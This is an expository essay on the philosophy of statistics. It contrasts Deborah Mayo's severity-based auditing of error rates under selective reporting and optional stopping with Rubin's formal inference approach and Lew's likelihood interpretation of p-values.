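Error rates describe what would happen over many repetitions. The psychologists John Kruschke and Torrin Liddell argue that these rates matter only to someone who wants to limit false alarms over a long run of imaginary data. Mayo (2018), in *Tour III Auditing*, answers that the repetitions are a way of finding out what the method could do in the case at hand. If a method nearly always reports an effect when there is none, it did a bad job with these data. She cites the psychologist Uri Simonsohn, who has used statistical tests to argue that certain published results were too regular to be genuine. Somebody's job may depend on such a finding, which concerns one particular data set.

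### Twenty tests and one report

In the same chapter, Mayo describes an audit as a check on whether the way researchers produced a result has lowered its severity or made that severity impossible to assess. An audit covers selection effects, violated assumptions in the statistical model, and obstacles to inferring a causal or theoretical claim from a statistical result.

Mayo's main example of a selection effect is a researcher who runs twenty tests and reports only the thirteenth. She takes the calculation from the sociologist Hanan Selvin, who wrote in the 1950s that the "actual level of significance is not 5 percent, but 64 percent!" The 64 percent is the familywise error rate for twenty independent tests. *Hunting and Snooping* (Mayo 1996) explains why the two percentages belong to different tests. If the researcher had chosen the thirteenth outcome in advance, the possible results would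 be larger and smaller differences on that outcome, and most of them would not lead to rejection. The hunter, Mayo's term for someone who searches but reports as if he hadn't, instead fixes the significance level and lets the outcome vary. He tests a null hypothesis only after seeing that the data will reject it, so every test he carries out ends in rejection. Mayo equates severity here with one minus the error rate, so it falls from 0.95 to 0.36.

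She doesn't want to ban searching. An *honest hunter* searches and then reports the error rate of the whole search. The simplest way to do this is Bonferroni's correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. If the thirteenth of twenty tests gave a p-value of 0.04, the corrected value is 0.8, which is not significant. A p-value of 0.001 would become 0.02, which is still significant at the 0.05 level. Selvin pointed out that if all twenty null hypotheses are true, four or more results would be significant only 1% of the time (the exact figure is 1.6%). A researcher who found four could therefore reject the idea that chance explains the whole set, though none of the four would have passed a severe test individually.

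Mayo describes a much larger search by the sociologist William Sewell. In the late 1940s he investigated whether nursing, weaning and toilet training were related to children's personalities, as popular Freudian theories held. He ran 460 tests, of which 18 were significant at the 0.05 level. Some of the 18 would have been easy to explain after the fact, such as the link between late bladder training and little nail biting. But chance alone would be expected to produce 23 significant results (5% of 460), whether or not the tests were independent. Sewell reported all the tests, not just the 18, and concluded that his results cast serious doubt on the Freudian advice.

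Mayo puts little weight on any particular correction, because the right one depends on what would count as a mistake. She takes an example from the statisticians Yosef Benjamini and Yoav Hochberg, in which a trial of a heart treatment tested 15 outcomes. Bonferroni's correction, which limits the chance of even one false rejection, leaves three significant results, on allergic reactions and bleeding. It excludes the reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095. Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, and with a limit of 5% it keeps the reduction in deaths. This method may suit someone deciding whether to recommend the treatment overall, since one false finding among several true ones would not overturn the decision.

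The 64% figure assumes that all twenty null hypotheses are true, and some researchers object to judging a method by its worst case. Clark Glymour and three colleagues raised this objection in 1987 while defending software that searches data for causal models. They said most researchers are already confident that some cause lies behind the patterns they find. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman complained that no empiricist could comfortably presume that everything varies at random. Mayo replies that a significance test is a tool for ruling out chance, so researchers who already have good grounds for ruling it out don't need the test. Those who do need it have to ask what the method would do if chance were the explanation. She is right that nobody has to believe the assumption to use it this way, but the exact figure depends on it. If only ten of the twenty null hypotheses are true, the chance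 of at least one false rejection is 40%, which is still eight times the stated rate.

Mayo also wants the statistics themselves to include the correction, and she thinks critics who give up error rates lose their best argument against researchers who fish for results. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people did better than chance at predicting which erotic picture they were about to see. Mayo says he openly admitted to fishing. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues mentioned this, but relied on a Bayesian analysis whose prior made the null hypothesis look comparatively good. Bem and his co-authors could then dismiss that analysis as a case of Lindley's paradox.

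Replacing p-values with Bayes factors (which compare how probable two hypotheses make the data) also fails to remove the effect of a search. An average 2.5 standard errors from zero is over twenty times as probable under the best-fitting alternative as under the null hypothesis, yet someone who tests twenty true null hypotheses will find at least one result that extreme about 22% of the time. A Bayesian can guard against this by giving each candidate a sceptical prior. Mayo grants this, but objects that Bayesians are free not to do so.

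### Biased choices and choices guided by the result

Selvin's calculation doesn't involve the researcher's motive. Suppose a researcher picks the thirteenth outcome before anyone has looked at the data, because she owns shares in the company and that outcome would raise their price. Her choice is biased, but she would test the thirteenth outcome in every repetition of the study, whatever the data looked like, so she would reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. The rate would also be 5% if she chose the outcome by rolling a twenty-sided die, because each outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive. But if a researcher with no stake in the result looks at the twenty differences and, out of curiosity, tests the most impressive one, his error rate is 64%.

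According to Mayo, the damage comes from choosing which correlation to test based on the correlation observed. The philosopher Ronald Giere showed in 1969 how bad this can get. A population of six people contains fifteen possible pairs. Suppose each pair has its own property, which one other person also has, so that exactly three of the six have it. A researcher who samples any two people will always find a property that both share, although only half of the population has it. In Giere's general version, which uses larger populations and samples, a researcher who hunts for a shared property and then calculates a 95% interval for how common it is gets an interval that misses the true value every time.

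Mayo's objection to hunters therefore doesn't depend on whether they are sincere. Karl Popper, whose philosophy of science influenced hers, demanded that scientists sincerely try to refute their theories. Error Statistics' *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014) interprets this as a demand on the test, since a scientist can sincerely look for flaws with a method that would never find any. Mayo's fictional villain, Dr Hack, runs a drug company whose trial failed on all ten planned outcomes. He orders his analyst to slice the data until some group of patients shows a benefit, then reports that benefit to shareholders. His defenders say it makes no difference whether he intended to keep trying. Mayo instead accuses him of claiming to have found an effect that chance would rarely produce, when his method produces such effects easily.

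The same distinction applies to stopping. A reader of Mayo's blog asked whether the sampling distribution should include the chance of a breakdown when a researcher plans to collect 40 observations but the equipment breaks after 20. In the comments on Error Statistics' *“Intentions (in your head)” is the code word for “error probabilities”*, Mayo answered that there was no error-statistical reason to include it, because it has no effect on what the test can show. A breakdown unrelated to the results doesn't make a false rejection more likely. This also answers part of Sprenger's worry that honest researchers could never state their full stopping rule, since they can leave out such accidents.

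Stopping because the result has just become significant is different. Mayo points out that if the researcher is willing to continue indefinitely, every possible outcome of the experiment rejects the null hypothesis. She quotes Bjørn Andersen and Per Holm, who wrote a statistics booklet for doctors and compare this to a boxing match in which only the reigning champion may strike and which ends when the contender is knocked out. The contender, who represents the null hypothesis, has little chance however good he is.

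### Searches that do no harm

Police who compare DNA from a crime scene with a database may go through thousands of non-matching profiles before they find a match. Mayo, drawing on a 2006 paper that she wrote with David Cox, argues that this search needs no correction, even though it looks like hunting. Hunting can lead someone to report an effect when there is none. Here everyone knows that the effect is real, because somebody left the DNA, and the police are looking for its source with a method that would very probably not match an innocent person. Each non-match also practically excludes one suspect, so it slightly strengthens the case against the person who does match. The statistician Philip Dawid asked readers to consider a database that covers the whole population. If only one person matched, it would be absurd to call the evidence against them weak because the police had checked everybody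 else.

The argument needs the rate of false matches to be low compared with the size of the database, which Mayo assumes. If an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a search through 10,000 innocent people will produce at least one false match about 1% of the time, and a search through a million will do so about 63% of the time. Dawid's complete database avoids this problem because it must include the true source, so any false match would appear alongside the true one. But a large database that may not include the culprit does expose the police to a hunter's kind of error, so a match found in it needs other supporting evidence.

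Mayo's other example of a harmless search is thalidomide. After doctors found that the drug caused birth defects in humans, scientists tried one animal after another until the defects appeared in New Zealand rabbits. They were trying to reproduce an effect they already knew was real, so the negative results in other animals did not make the finding in rabbits less credible.

### When nobody can work out the error rate

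In real data the twenty outcomes are usually related, and Selvin warned that the true level would then be extremely difficult to compute. Mayo thinks this matters little if the aim is to learn that the stated 5% is wrong. The problem is harder when someone searches without keeping count, or without any limit on what to try, because there may be no way even to estimate the error rate. Her rule is that being unable to compute error probabilities, "even approximately, entails low severity". It is up to the researcher to show that the inference is valid.

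Mayo sees not knowing how somebody produced a result as a reason to distrust it, whereas Barnard argued that outsiders should ignore the researcher's plan because they cannot know it.

An unknown probability is not necessarily low. A researcher who ran exactly one planned test and then lost her notes did run a severe test, even if she cannot prove it. Mayo's rule makes sense as a rule about what researchers are entitled to claim, but severity then depends on the available records as well as on the procedure. An honest researcher with poor records therefore gets the same verdict as one who hunted for a significant result and kept no records.

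In Mayo's 1996 account, a researcher whose formal error rate is high or unknown may still argue informally that the result is not a fluke, if the argument is of a kind that would rarely mislead. A strong feeling that the conclusion is right does not count as an argument. She mentions oncologists who credit the major advances in chemotherapy to looking back over small groups of patients.

### Model assumptions and the step to wider claims

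A p-value can be wrong even if the researcher planned, ran and reported a single test, because the statistical model behind it may not fit. Mayo uses the example of microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Suppose a laboratory processes all the samples from sick patients on Monday and all those from healthy people on Tuesday. A different technician, a new batch of chemicals or even a change in ozone levels can then produce differences between the groups that are larger than any effect of the disease. This happened in a 2010 study of the genetics of longevity, where the researchers had processed samples from centenarians differently from those of the comparison group. When they ran the samples in the same batch, the significant difference disappeared. Processing samples in random order prevents this problem, because differences between the days then affect the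 groups only by chance, which the p-value takes into account. Errors of this kind do not depend on anyone's intentions.

Researchers often check such assumptions with the same data that made them suspicious, for example by testing for dependence after noticing that successive observations seem to influence one another. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz accused standard statisticians of inconsistency for teaching these tests while condemning people who pick out correlations after seeing the data. Mayo replies that the double use matters only if it makes an error harder to detect. When the question is whether *these* observations were independent, they are likely to provide a better test than new observations would. She concludes that researchers need to specify a hypothesis in advance only where leaving it open would change the error rate without anyone reporting the change.

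Evidence that an effect is real does not establish what causes it. The psychologist Paul Meehl warned that in the social sciences everything correlates with everything to some extent. A researcher who treats a real correlation as proof of a favourite causal theory would therefore often endorse false theories, however small the p-value. Mayo says that severely testing a correlation does not amount to severely testing a particular interpretation of it, because the interpretation can be wrong in additional ways.

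Extending a result to other places raises the same problem. Mayo describes a randomised trial, reported by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, in which free school uniforms reduced teenage pregnancies by encouraging girls to stay in school. In schools that combined the uniforms with lessons about HIV and AIDS, pregnancies were no lower than in schools that had received nothing. Researchers later offered several explanations, none of which the trial had tested. One was that the lessons, which stressed abstinence before marriage, encouraged girls to marry. Auditors at this stage have to ask how the claim could be false in the new setting and whether anyone has checked.

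### Does every design feature reflect an intention?

Mayo's reply to the argument from intentions is that every feature of an experiment "could be said to reflect intentions". Taking account of the sample size does not mean studying the researcher's psychology, and she sees no reason to say that taking account of the stopping rule does. She thinks critics say so because they accept the likelihood principle, which leaves the sampling plan out of the analysis once the data are in. The plan therefore seems to them to exist only in the researcher's head.

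In Error Statistics' *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo recalls a joke her colleague I. J. Good, a Bayesian, liked to tell. He said a follower of Fisher could cheat by inventing an excuse to stop as soon as the results looked good, much as a gambler might quit while winning. Mayo eventually told him that people who use error rates must report the rate for the whole procedure, so they gain nothing by stopping when ahead, and that the Bayesian was the one allowed to cheat. Good said he had never thought of it that way.

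Livengood rejects the comparison with sample size because a stopping rule is itself an intention, whereas sample size is what he calls "a property with a life of its own". He makes this objection on behalf of the argument's defenders, though he resists the argument on other grounds.

Much of Mayo's reply still holds, because much of what she wants to audit is what people did. A researcher who tests after 10, 20 and 30 patients has carried out three tests, and the nineteen tests in the drawer took place whether or not anybody planned them. The number of tests, like the sample size, exists apart from the researcher's intention. Mayo says that researchers who test repeatedly "really did something different", and that a false report of the error rate will mislead anyone who repeats the study. By Armitage's figures, a team that compares two painkillers after every patient, up to thirty, will reject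 a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time, so a reported rate of 5% would be badly misleading.

The case of the twelve flies is harder for Mayo. Both researchers caught the same flies in the same order, ran one test and stopped. They differ only in what they would have done if the twelfth fly had had white eyes. Mayo can correctly say that the two plans allow different results, but the comparison with sample size cannot show that this matters, because only the plans differ here. Livengood's answer is also limited. It applies only to rules that exist only in the researcher's head, not to rules written into a trial protocol or built into a counting machine.

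Mayo is less definite about plans that researchers never had to carry out. In a note in her 1996 book, she considers an experimenter who was prepared to keep trying but got a significant result at the first attempt. She allows that it seems unwarranted to treat this experimenter differently from one who planned a single test, and says that the stated and overall error rates hardly differ. That is right if we count only the attempts that took place. If we also count those the experimenter was prepared to make, the error rate is about 8% for a plan with two tests and 100% for one with no limit. The scientist in Berger and Wolpert's story is in this position, since he had a significant average after 100 observations and would otherwise have taken 100 more. The number of tests in an audit of his work depends on whether it includes the second one, which he never had to run.

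Mayo admits that she is taking sides in favour of one description of the test when she calls 64% the "actual" level for the hunter. She defends this choice on the grounds that the researcher set out to rule out chance, and that given this aim nobody can leave the searching out of the description. The question remains open among people who work on severity. A 2026 call for papers on Error Statistics, partly prompted by the thirtieth anniversary of her 1996 book, invites work on whether recent controversies over error probabilities challenge this way of reasoning.

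## Second remedy: count only the publicly reported procedure

Mayo puts the "actual" error rate at 64% when a researcher runs twenty tests and reports one, because she counts everything the researcher did. Rubin, a psychologist at Durham University, counts only what the researcher publicly reported, which he calls the *formal inference approach*. The reported inference determines which null hypothesis the researcher tested, how many tests count and which error rate applies. If the researcher reports a claim about the thirteenth outcome based on one test of it, the error rate is 5%. The other nineteen tests explain why the researcher reported this one, but Rubin does not count them as part of the test.

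Readers then don't need to know anyone's private plans, and researchers can keep their p-values. Rubin doesn't deny that researchers p-hack or that this can mislead people, and he accepts that Mayo's figure follows from her description of the test. He denies only that p-hacking changes the error rate of the reported inference.

### Three kinds of inference

In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) imagines a study that compares women and men on twenty attitudes, three of them political (abortion, environmentalism and the death penalty). If the researcher tests each of these three at the 0.05 threshold, the error rate depends on what she then claims.

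A researcher might make an *individual inference*, for example that women and men differ in their attitudes to abortion. Only the abortion test can lead her to this claim, so she has one chance of making it wrongly, and the error rate is 5%. The rate stays at 5% even if she also tests attitudes to pizza and ice cream, whether or not she reports those tests.

She might instead claim that women and men differ on at least one of the three attitudes. The null hypothesis is now that they differ on none of them, and a significant result on any of the three tests is enough to reject it. This is a *union-intersection inference*. (The name comes from set theory. The claim joins three differences with "or", which makes a union, and the null hypothesis joins three absences with "and", which makes an intersection.) She has three chances to go wrong, so if the tests are independent the error rate is the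 familywise one:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^3 = 0.143

Finally, she might claim that women and men differ on all three attitudes, which is an *intersection-union inference* and requires three significant results. The error rate is highest when two of the differences are so large that their tests always detect them and the third difference does not exist. She then makes an error whenever the third test is significant, which happens 5% of the time. If none of the differences exists and the tests are independent, she makes an error only once in 8,000 repetitions.

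| Inference | Claim | Significant results needed | Type I error rate with three tests at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | They differ on abortion | The abortion test | 0.05 |
| Union-intersection | They differ on at least one attitude | Any one of the three | 0.143 if the tests are independent |
| Intersection-union | They differ on all three attitudes | All three | 0.05 at most |

Error rates can still be too high under this approach, but readers can see the problem in the report. Rubin gives the example of a researcher who writes that women have "significantly more left-wing attitudes" than men and cites p-values of 0.011 for abortion, 0.979 for environmentalism and 0.150 for the death penalty. The claim relies on three tests, and one significant result was evidently enough to make it, so the error rate is 0.143 rather than 0.05. Any reader can correct for this with Bonferroni's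 method, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.017. The claim still holds because 0.011 is below that threshold.

Rubin thinks such cases are uncommon. He cites a 2023 review by García-Pérez of 109 articles from two psychology journals, in which every case of multiple testing consisted of single tests of separate hypotheses. In *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), Rubin attributes much of the confusion to people saying that multiple testing inflates the error rate without specifying which error rate they mean.

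### One outlier

Rubin's main example is a researcher who compares the self-esteem of men and women. The test gives t(326) = 1.88 and a p-value of 0.061. (The t is the observed difference measured in standard errors, and 326 is two less than the number of participants.) One participant's score is an outlier, about three standard deviations from the average. The researcher removes this person, repeats the test and gets t(325) = 2.16 and a p-value of 0.032. The researcher's paper reports only the second result.

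An auditor who follows Mayo counts two tests, because either could have produced a significant result and the researcher would have reported whichever did. The procedure the researcher performed therefore has an error rate of up to 1 − 0.95^2 = 0.098.

Rubin counts one. He argues that the two tests concern different *statistical* null hypotheses even though the scientific question is the same. A statistical hypothesis describes the population that a particular procedure samples from, and removing outliers changes the procedure and, slightly, the sampling distribution. The report makes an individual inference about data without outliers. The imagined repetitions that fix its error rate therefore always remove outliers, and 5% of them reject a true null hypothesis. Rubin compares calling 0.098 an inflated version of 0.05 to saying that someone's height has been inflated because their friend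 is taller. (He also accuses auditors of a fallacy of division, since they apply to one hypothesis a rate that belongs to a pair.)

Disclosure would not settle the disagreement. Suppose the researcher reports both results and says she removed the outlier because the full sample gave nothing significant. Rubin would still assign each test an error rate of 0.05, provided she presents them as two separate inferences. He would use the familywise rate only if she claimed a significant result "either including outliers, excluding outliers, or in both cases". She would then need a p-value of 0.025 or less on one of the tests, so her result of 0.032 would not be significant. Mayo agrees with Rubin about that claim.

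The figure of 0.098 is also too high for this example, because it is calculated as if the two tests were independent. Rubin notes that it is only an upper bound. Here the tests share 327 of their 328 participants, so they nearly always agree. Removing the outlier moved t by 0.28. If removing one always moved t by about that much, up or down, the second test would add false positives only in repetitions where the first t falls just short of the threshold and the second just passes it. That is about 2% of repetitions, so the error rate of the performed procedure would be about 7%. A researcher who is willing to remove an outlier may be willing to try other things too, and then the rate is higher by an amount that is hard to calculate.

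The gap is larger in another of Rubin's examples. A researcher tests a joint null hypothesis with twenty parts and divides the 0.05 threshold by twenty, which gives 0.0025. The smallest p-value is 0.004, so nothing is significant. She sets this analysis aside and builds a new joint hypothesis from ten of the twenty parts, deliberately including the one with the p-value of 0.004. The threshold is now 0.005, so she can reject the new hypothesis. Rubin says the error rate is still 5%, because the reported claim covers ten tests and she corrected for ten.

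If all twenty null hypotheses are true and the tests are independent, a researcher who works this way will reject in about 9.5% of repetitions. Under Rubin's argument, she could also include fewer than ten parts. With five parts, the threshold would be 0.01 and she would reject 18% of the time. With one part, she would again be running twenty tests and reporting one, and she would reject 64% of the time. Rubin's safeguard is that she has to give a theoretical reason for the parts she includes, and reviewers can reject a bad reason.

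### Stopping rules and analyses chosen after a look

Rubin treats optional stopping the same way. Suppose a researcher tests after 270, 280 and 290 participants, finds nothing, and gets a significant result at 300. If the report mentions only the last test, the repetitions that matter for Rubin all have 300 participants, and 5% of them would reject a true null hypothesis.

He compares this to someone who throws a twenty-sided die until it shows an 8, which happens on the twentieth throw. The chance of an 8 on that throw was 5%, even though the chance of at least one 8 in twenty throws is 64%. This is correct, but a listener who knew the procedure would learn nothing from the report about whether the die is fair, unless it also gave the number of throws. A person who throws until an 8 appears will always be able to report one, whether the die is fair or loaded.

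In the twelve-fly example, this approach makes the p-value independent of the researcher's private plan but not of the reported stopping rule. A report that nine of twelve flies had white eyes, with no stopping rule given, would yield a p-value of 0.073 whatever the researcher had in mind. A report that sampling continued until the third red-eyed fly would yield 0.033. Savage thought the rule irrelevant even when the experimenter had announced it, so this is a much smaller concession to Barnard's argument than the Bayesians want. Sprenger's malicious experimenter, who reports a rule she never followed, would get the p-value that matches her false report.

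The approach is more attractive when researchers look at their data before choosing a test. Without it, an auditor of the noise-blast studies has to know what each team would have tested on other data. Rubin considers a similar case, in which a researcher adds a control variable because it turned out to be correlated with the outcome. He imagines repetitions that always include that variable, so anyone can work out the error rate from the report.

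### Private thoughts and public claims

Rubin draws on Fisher, who held that the populations in a significance test have "no objective reality" and are products of the statistician's imagination. Nobody repeats a study endlessly on a population where the null hypothesis is true. If the repetitions are imaginary, Rubin sees no reason they must include the researcher's unreported behaviour. The researcher specifies a population and a procedure and calculates the error rate from them.

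That answers the objection that his repetitions are unreal, since Mayo's are imaginary too. But it doesn't show that his are more useful, because imagined repetitions teach us less when they leave out conditions that affect real results.

He also relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the *context of discovery*, or how scientists come to think of something, and the *context of justification*, or the reasons that support it. If a chemist gets an idea from a dream, the dream is no evidence for or against the idea. Rubin puts p-hacking in the context of discovery, as one way a researcher might arrive at a test, whereas Mayo puts the selection of hypotheses and data in the context of justification.

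The two of them agree that a biased choice does not harm the error rate if it does not depend on the result, as when a researcher tests an outcome because she owns shares in the company. Rubin extends this to researchers who choose the outcome because its test was significant. He says that in both cases a bias influenced which test the researcher specified, and the public can examine that test on its merits. But a choice guided by the data can guarantee the result, as in Giere's example of the six people, so it seems wrong to treat it like a choice prompted by a dream or a shareholding, which has no connection with how the data turned out.

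Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, finds a fuller version of the distinction in Popper, who separated the private world of beliefs and intentions from the public world of problems, theories and arguments, and placed science in the public one. Popper also required hypotheses to be testable by anyone. Rubin argues that Mayo's approach has trouble meeting this requirement, because other researchers cannot repeat a procedure that its author has partly concealed.

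Popper had his own measure of severity. He divided the probability of the evidence if both the hypothesis and accepted background knowledge are true by its probability given the background knowledge alone:

severity = p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

Here e is the evidence, h the hypothesis and b the background knowledge. The formula has no term for how the researcher chose them. Popper wanted tests to be sincere attempts at refutation, but said he didn't mean this psychologically. A test is sincere in his sense if the evidence has a probability well below one half given the background knowledge, and if the hypothesis competes with an accepted rival that predicts something different. Rubin concludes that a p-hacked result can pass a severe and sincere test in Popper's sense.

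This depends on how one describes the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis gives the thirteenth test an 80% chance of being significant, and background knowledge implies that there are no effects. If the evidence is "the thirteenth test was significant", its probability on background knowledge is 0.05, and Popper's measure is 16. If the evidence is "at least one of twenty independent tests was significant", the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.64, and the measure is about 1.4. Under the second description, the evidence isn't improbable on background knowledge, so the test isn't sincere. Popper's formula doesn't determine which description to use, and Rubin and Mayo would choose differently.

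Rubin has a stronger argument, based on an example by Mayo and David Cox. A researcher plans to fit a straight line relating two quantities, but then fits one relating their logarithms instead. Mayo and Cox say that no correction is necessary if the researcher switched because the logarithms fit the model's assumptions better, but one is necessary if the researcher tried both and kept the more significant result. Rubin asks what happens when the logarithms fit better *and* give the more significant result. An auditor then has to find out why the researcher switched, which perhaps only the researcher knows. Rubin's approach doesn't require the auditor to find this out.

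### Jelly beans, and what happens to bias

If the error rate doesn't account for selective reporting, there has to be another way to detect it. Rubin relies on criticism of the *substantive* claim, the wider scientific statement that a researcher draws from a statistical result. His example comes from a 2011 Randall Munroe cartoon in which scientists test whether jelly beans cause acne.

In Rubin's version, a researcher claims that eating jelly beans causes acne. The only evidence in the report is that people who ate green jelly beans had significantly more acne than a control group (p = 0.009). The researcher also tested nineteen other colours, found nothing significant, and did not report those tests. An auditor would set the familywise error rate at 64%, and Bonferroni's correction would raise the p-value to 0.18. Rubin keeps the error rate at 5% because the statistical inference is about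 green jelly beans only. The missing results may still matter for the claim about jelly beans in general.

He says that whether the nineteen unreported results matter depends on what a non-significant result means. If the tests were good enough to detect an effect, each result is evidence that jelly beans do not cause acne, and hiding them distorts the case. If the tests were weak, the results are no evidence either way, and the researcher can leave them out. It would be worse to hide a significant result that red jelly beans *reduced* acne. Missing results also matter only if they are relevant to the claim about jelly beans, so a test that found nothing for M&Ms could go unreported.

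In this example the missing results would matter a great deal. The green test had 328 participants. Split into two equal groups, that many people give a test about an 85% chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation. If every colour had an effect that large, it would be practically impossible for nineteen tests in a row to miss it.

Readers cannot weigh results they don't know about, and Rubin relies on them to notice what is missing. A reviewer might ask why a researcher interested in jelly beans tested only green ones. Rubin adds that such imaginative criticism can also bring up tests the researcher never thought of, which no audit of past work would reveal. He therefore sees little need for preregistration. Like Popper, he expects the "friendly-hostile cooperation of scientists", who have different biases and are keen to refute one another's favourite theories, to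 overcome bias.

But the reviewer's question depends on the report including the word "green". Rubin considers a researcher who leaves out the colour to avoid awkward questions and reports only that people who ate jelly beans had more acne. He holds that this does not affect the validity of the error rate either, since every statistical inference leaves out some variables, and future studies may reveal that the colour mattered. Even if he is right, reviewers of this paper would have no reason for suspicion, so criticism of the public claim, which works well against a clumsy selective report, works badly against a careful one.

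### Goeman's objection

The statistician Jelle Goeman criticized an earlier version of the argument in a 2022 review of Rubin's paper *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*. He says that Rubin mistakes an example for a definition. Textbooks often explain the familywise error rate by supposing that none of the twenty colours causes acne, which gives a rate of 64%. In its strong form, though, the rate is the probability of at least one false claim whatever the mix of true and false null hypotheses. If two of the colours do cause acne, the uncorrected tests still produce at least one false claim 60% of the time. Researchers who want to avoid false claims about particular colours therefore have a reason to control this rate, even if they have no interest in the hypothesis that every colour is harmless.

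Goeman also finds Rubin's rule illogical. Suppose that the tests of teal and mauve jelly beans give significant results without correction. Rubin allows the researcher to say that teal and mauve jelly beans cause acne, but not that at least one colour does, although the second statement follows from the first. Rubin's web page *multiple testing* confirms this. It accepts a link between green jelly beans and acne at the 0.05 threshold, but requires a correction for the conclusion that "jelly beans of one or more colours cause acne".

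In his 2026 paper, Rubin replies that Goeman confuses hypotheses that are interchangeable parts of one joint hypothesis with hypotheses that stand alone, and that each kind needs its own error rate. This distinction does remove the contradiction. If no colour has an effect, a researcher who would have claimed that at least one does only after a significant result for teal has a 5% chance of making that claim wrongly. A researcher who would have claimed it after a significant result for any colour has a 64% chance. They use the same words, but their error rates differ because they would have made the claim after different results.

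Yet this brings back the question that the formal inference approach was supposed to make unnecessary. The scientists in the cartoon would have announced a link with any colour that gave a significant result, and they named green in their report only because it was the one that did. Rubin can answer that only the colour named in the report matters, but then his rule for separating the two kinds of inference no longer depends on what makes their error rates different.

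Goeman would consider uncorrected tests if a researcher presented all twenty results side by side with equal emphasis. The epidemiologist and statistician Sander Greenland, in another 2022 review of the same paper, agreed with Rubin and wrote that many specialists in epidemiological methods have long held this position. His one complaint was that Rubin ignored a middle way, hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together. These models usually move an estimate that stands out towards the others, and move it further when there is less data behind it. A fluke for green jelly beans would shrink without anyone having to choose a threshold, but fitting the model would still require the other nineteen results.

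### The Texas sharpshooter

Mayo illustrates her objection to hidden selection with a poor marksman who fires at a barn wall, paints a target around a cluster of bullet holes, and shows his friends the bullseyes as proof of his skill. He could have produced bullseyes this way however badly he shot, so in her terms they are bad evidence and his skill has not been tested.

Rubin agrees that the marksman is a fraud and that the bullseyes don't show skill, but he thinks one statistical statement is still correct. Suppose that a shot fired at random has a one in ten chance of landing inside the painted circle, and that the report describes six shots, all of which hit it. The probability of six random shots all hitting the circle is one in a million. That calculation describes an imaginary marksman who follows the reported procedure, so it is correct whatever the real marksman did with the paint.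 Rubin compares it to a bathroom scale, whose random measurement error stays the same when somebody lies about their weight.

Rubin takes this position because he thinks an error rate covers only random error. It describes an imaginary situation in which every assumption of the test holds and only chance can cause a mistake. Rubin says an error rate remains valid when those assumptions are false, just as an argument can be logically valid when its premises are false. For example, "all cats are grey and x is a cat, so x is grey" is a valid argument even though not all cats are grey. He would therefore say that the mistake in Mayo's microarray example undermines the conclusion about the disease but doesn't affect the error rate.

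This is consistent, but it is hard to see what the marksman's friends could do with the one-in-a-million figure. They wanted to infer from it that he is a good shot, because a poor one would hardly ever manage this. That inference works only if the target was on the wall before he fired. Everyone who uses a p-value to argue that an effect is real makes a similar inference, and Rubin defends the number by giving that inference up.

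The error rate of the reported procedure still has two uses. First, the report describes a test that anyone can now carry out. If the friends hand the marksman a gun and ask for six more shots at the same circle, the figure of one in a million applies to the new shots, and Rubin does say that a nominal error rate tells us what to expect from exact repetitions of the reported test. The report is therefore a good proposal for a new study, but that doesn't make the old bullet holes evidence. Second, the number is useful to readers who already have good reason to believe that the researcher hid nothing, because the reported and performed procedures are then the same and Mayo would arrive at the same number.

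Rubin applies the same division to a well-known demonstration by the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn. In 2011 they tried different analyses of a real experiment until one appeared to show that listening to the Beatles' song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger. The p-value was 0.040 when the analysis adjusted for the age of each participant's father and 0.33 when it did not. In simulations, they found that measuring two related outcomes and also testing their average raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Rubin replies that 9.5% is the error rate for a joint claim about all three tests, which nobody in the demonstration makes. He suggests that the result about the song may be a *true* positive that the researchers misinterpreted, perhaps reflecting some real but trivial difference between the groups.

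That does not fit this case well. A song cannot change a listener's date of birth. If listeners were assigned to songs at random, the groups came from the same population and the null hypothesis about their ages was true, so a significant difference was a false positive. Critical discussion would stop anyone from believing that the song makes people younger, as Rubin says, because the claim is absurd. Such discussion gives much less protection against p-hacked claims that sound sensible.

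Rubin concludes that if reported error rates are correct, they cannot explain the *replication crisis*, the discovery that many published findings do not reappear when other researchers repeat the studies. He blames mistakes in theory and method that researchers have not noticed, such as a difference between the original study and its repetition that nobody knew would matter. But, as he points out himself, an error rate isn't the share of rejected hypotheses that are true, so many published findings can be false even if their reported error rates are correct. If a hundred researchers each test twenty true null hypotheses and publish only the significant results, they will publish about a hundred findings, all false, each with a reported error rate of 5%.

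### Lew's p-values without error rates

Michael Lew, a pharmacologist at the University of Melbourne, also wants to leave p-values uncorrected, but for a different reason. In *To P or not to P* (2013), he argues that a p-value is not an error rate. An error rate depends on how experimenters act on results and is settled before the data exist, while a p-value comes from the data. Lew thinks people are confused about both mainly because they treat one as the other.

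Lew simulated a million experiments, each comparing two groups of ten, with true differences ranging from −4 to 4 standard deviations. He then looked at the true differences in the experiments with a p-value close to 0.01. A difference of 1.5 standard deviations was about 17 times as likely as no difference to produce such a p-value, and a difference of 2 standard deviations was about six times as likely. Plotting these figures for every possible difference gives a likelihood function. For a given test and sample size, each p-value corresponds to one such function, so Lew treats the p-value as an index that identifies it.

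On this account a p-value needs no correction for the stopping rule, because the rule does not alter the likelihood function, as the twelve flies show. A corrected p-value would indicate the wrong likelihood function. But p-values work as an index to likelihood functions only if everyone calculates them in the same way. The fly data give one likelihood function but two p-values, so researchers would have to agree to calculate as if the final sample size had been fixed from the start.

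Rubin recommends the same calculation for a researcher who stopped at a significant result without saying so. He and Lew would therefore report the same uncorrected p-value, but Rubin interprets it as the error rate of a hypothetical test, and Lew as a guide to which effects the data support. Readers can apply Lew's interpretation to the data in front of them, but it has the same difficulty with the persistent experimenter as the Bayesians' approach. For both of the researchers who stopped at 169 observations, the one who planned to and the one who sampled until the result was significant, the best-supported value makes the data about seven times as probable as zero does.

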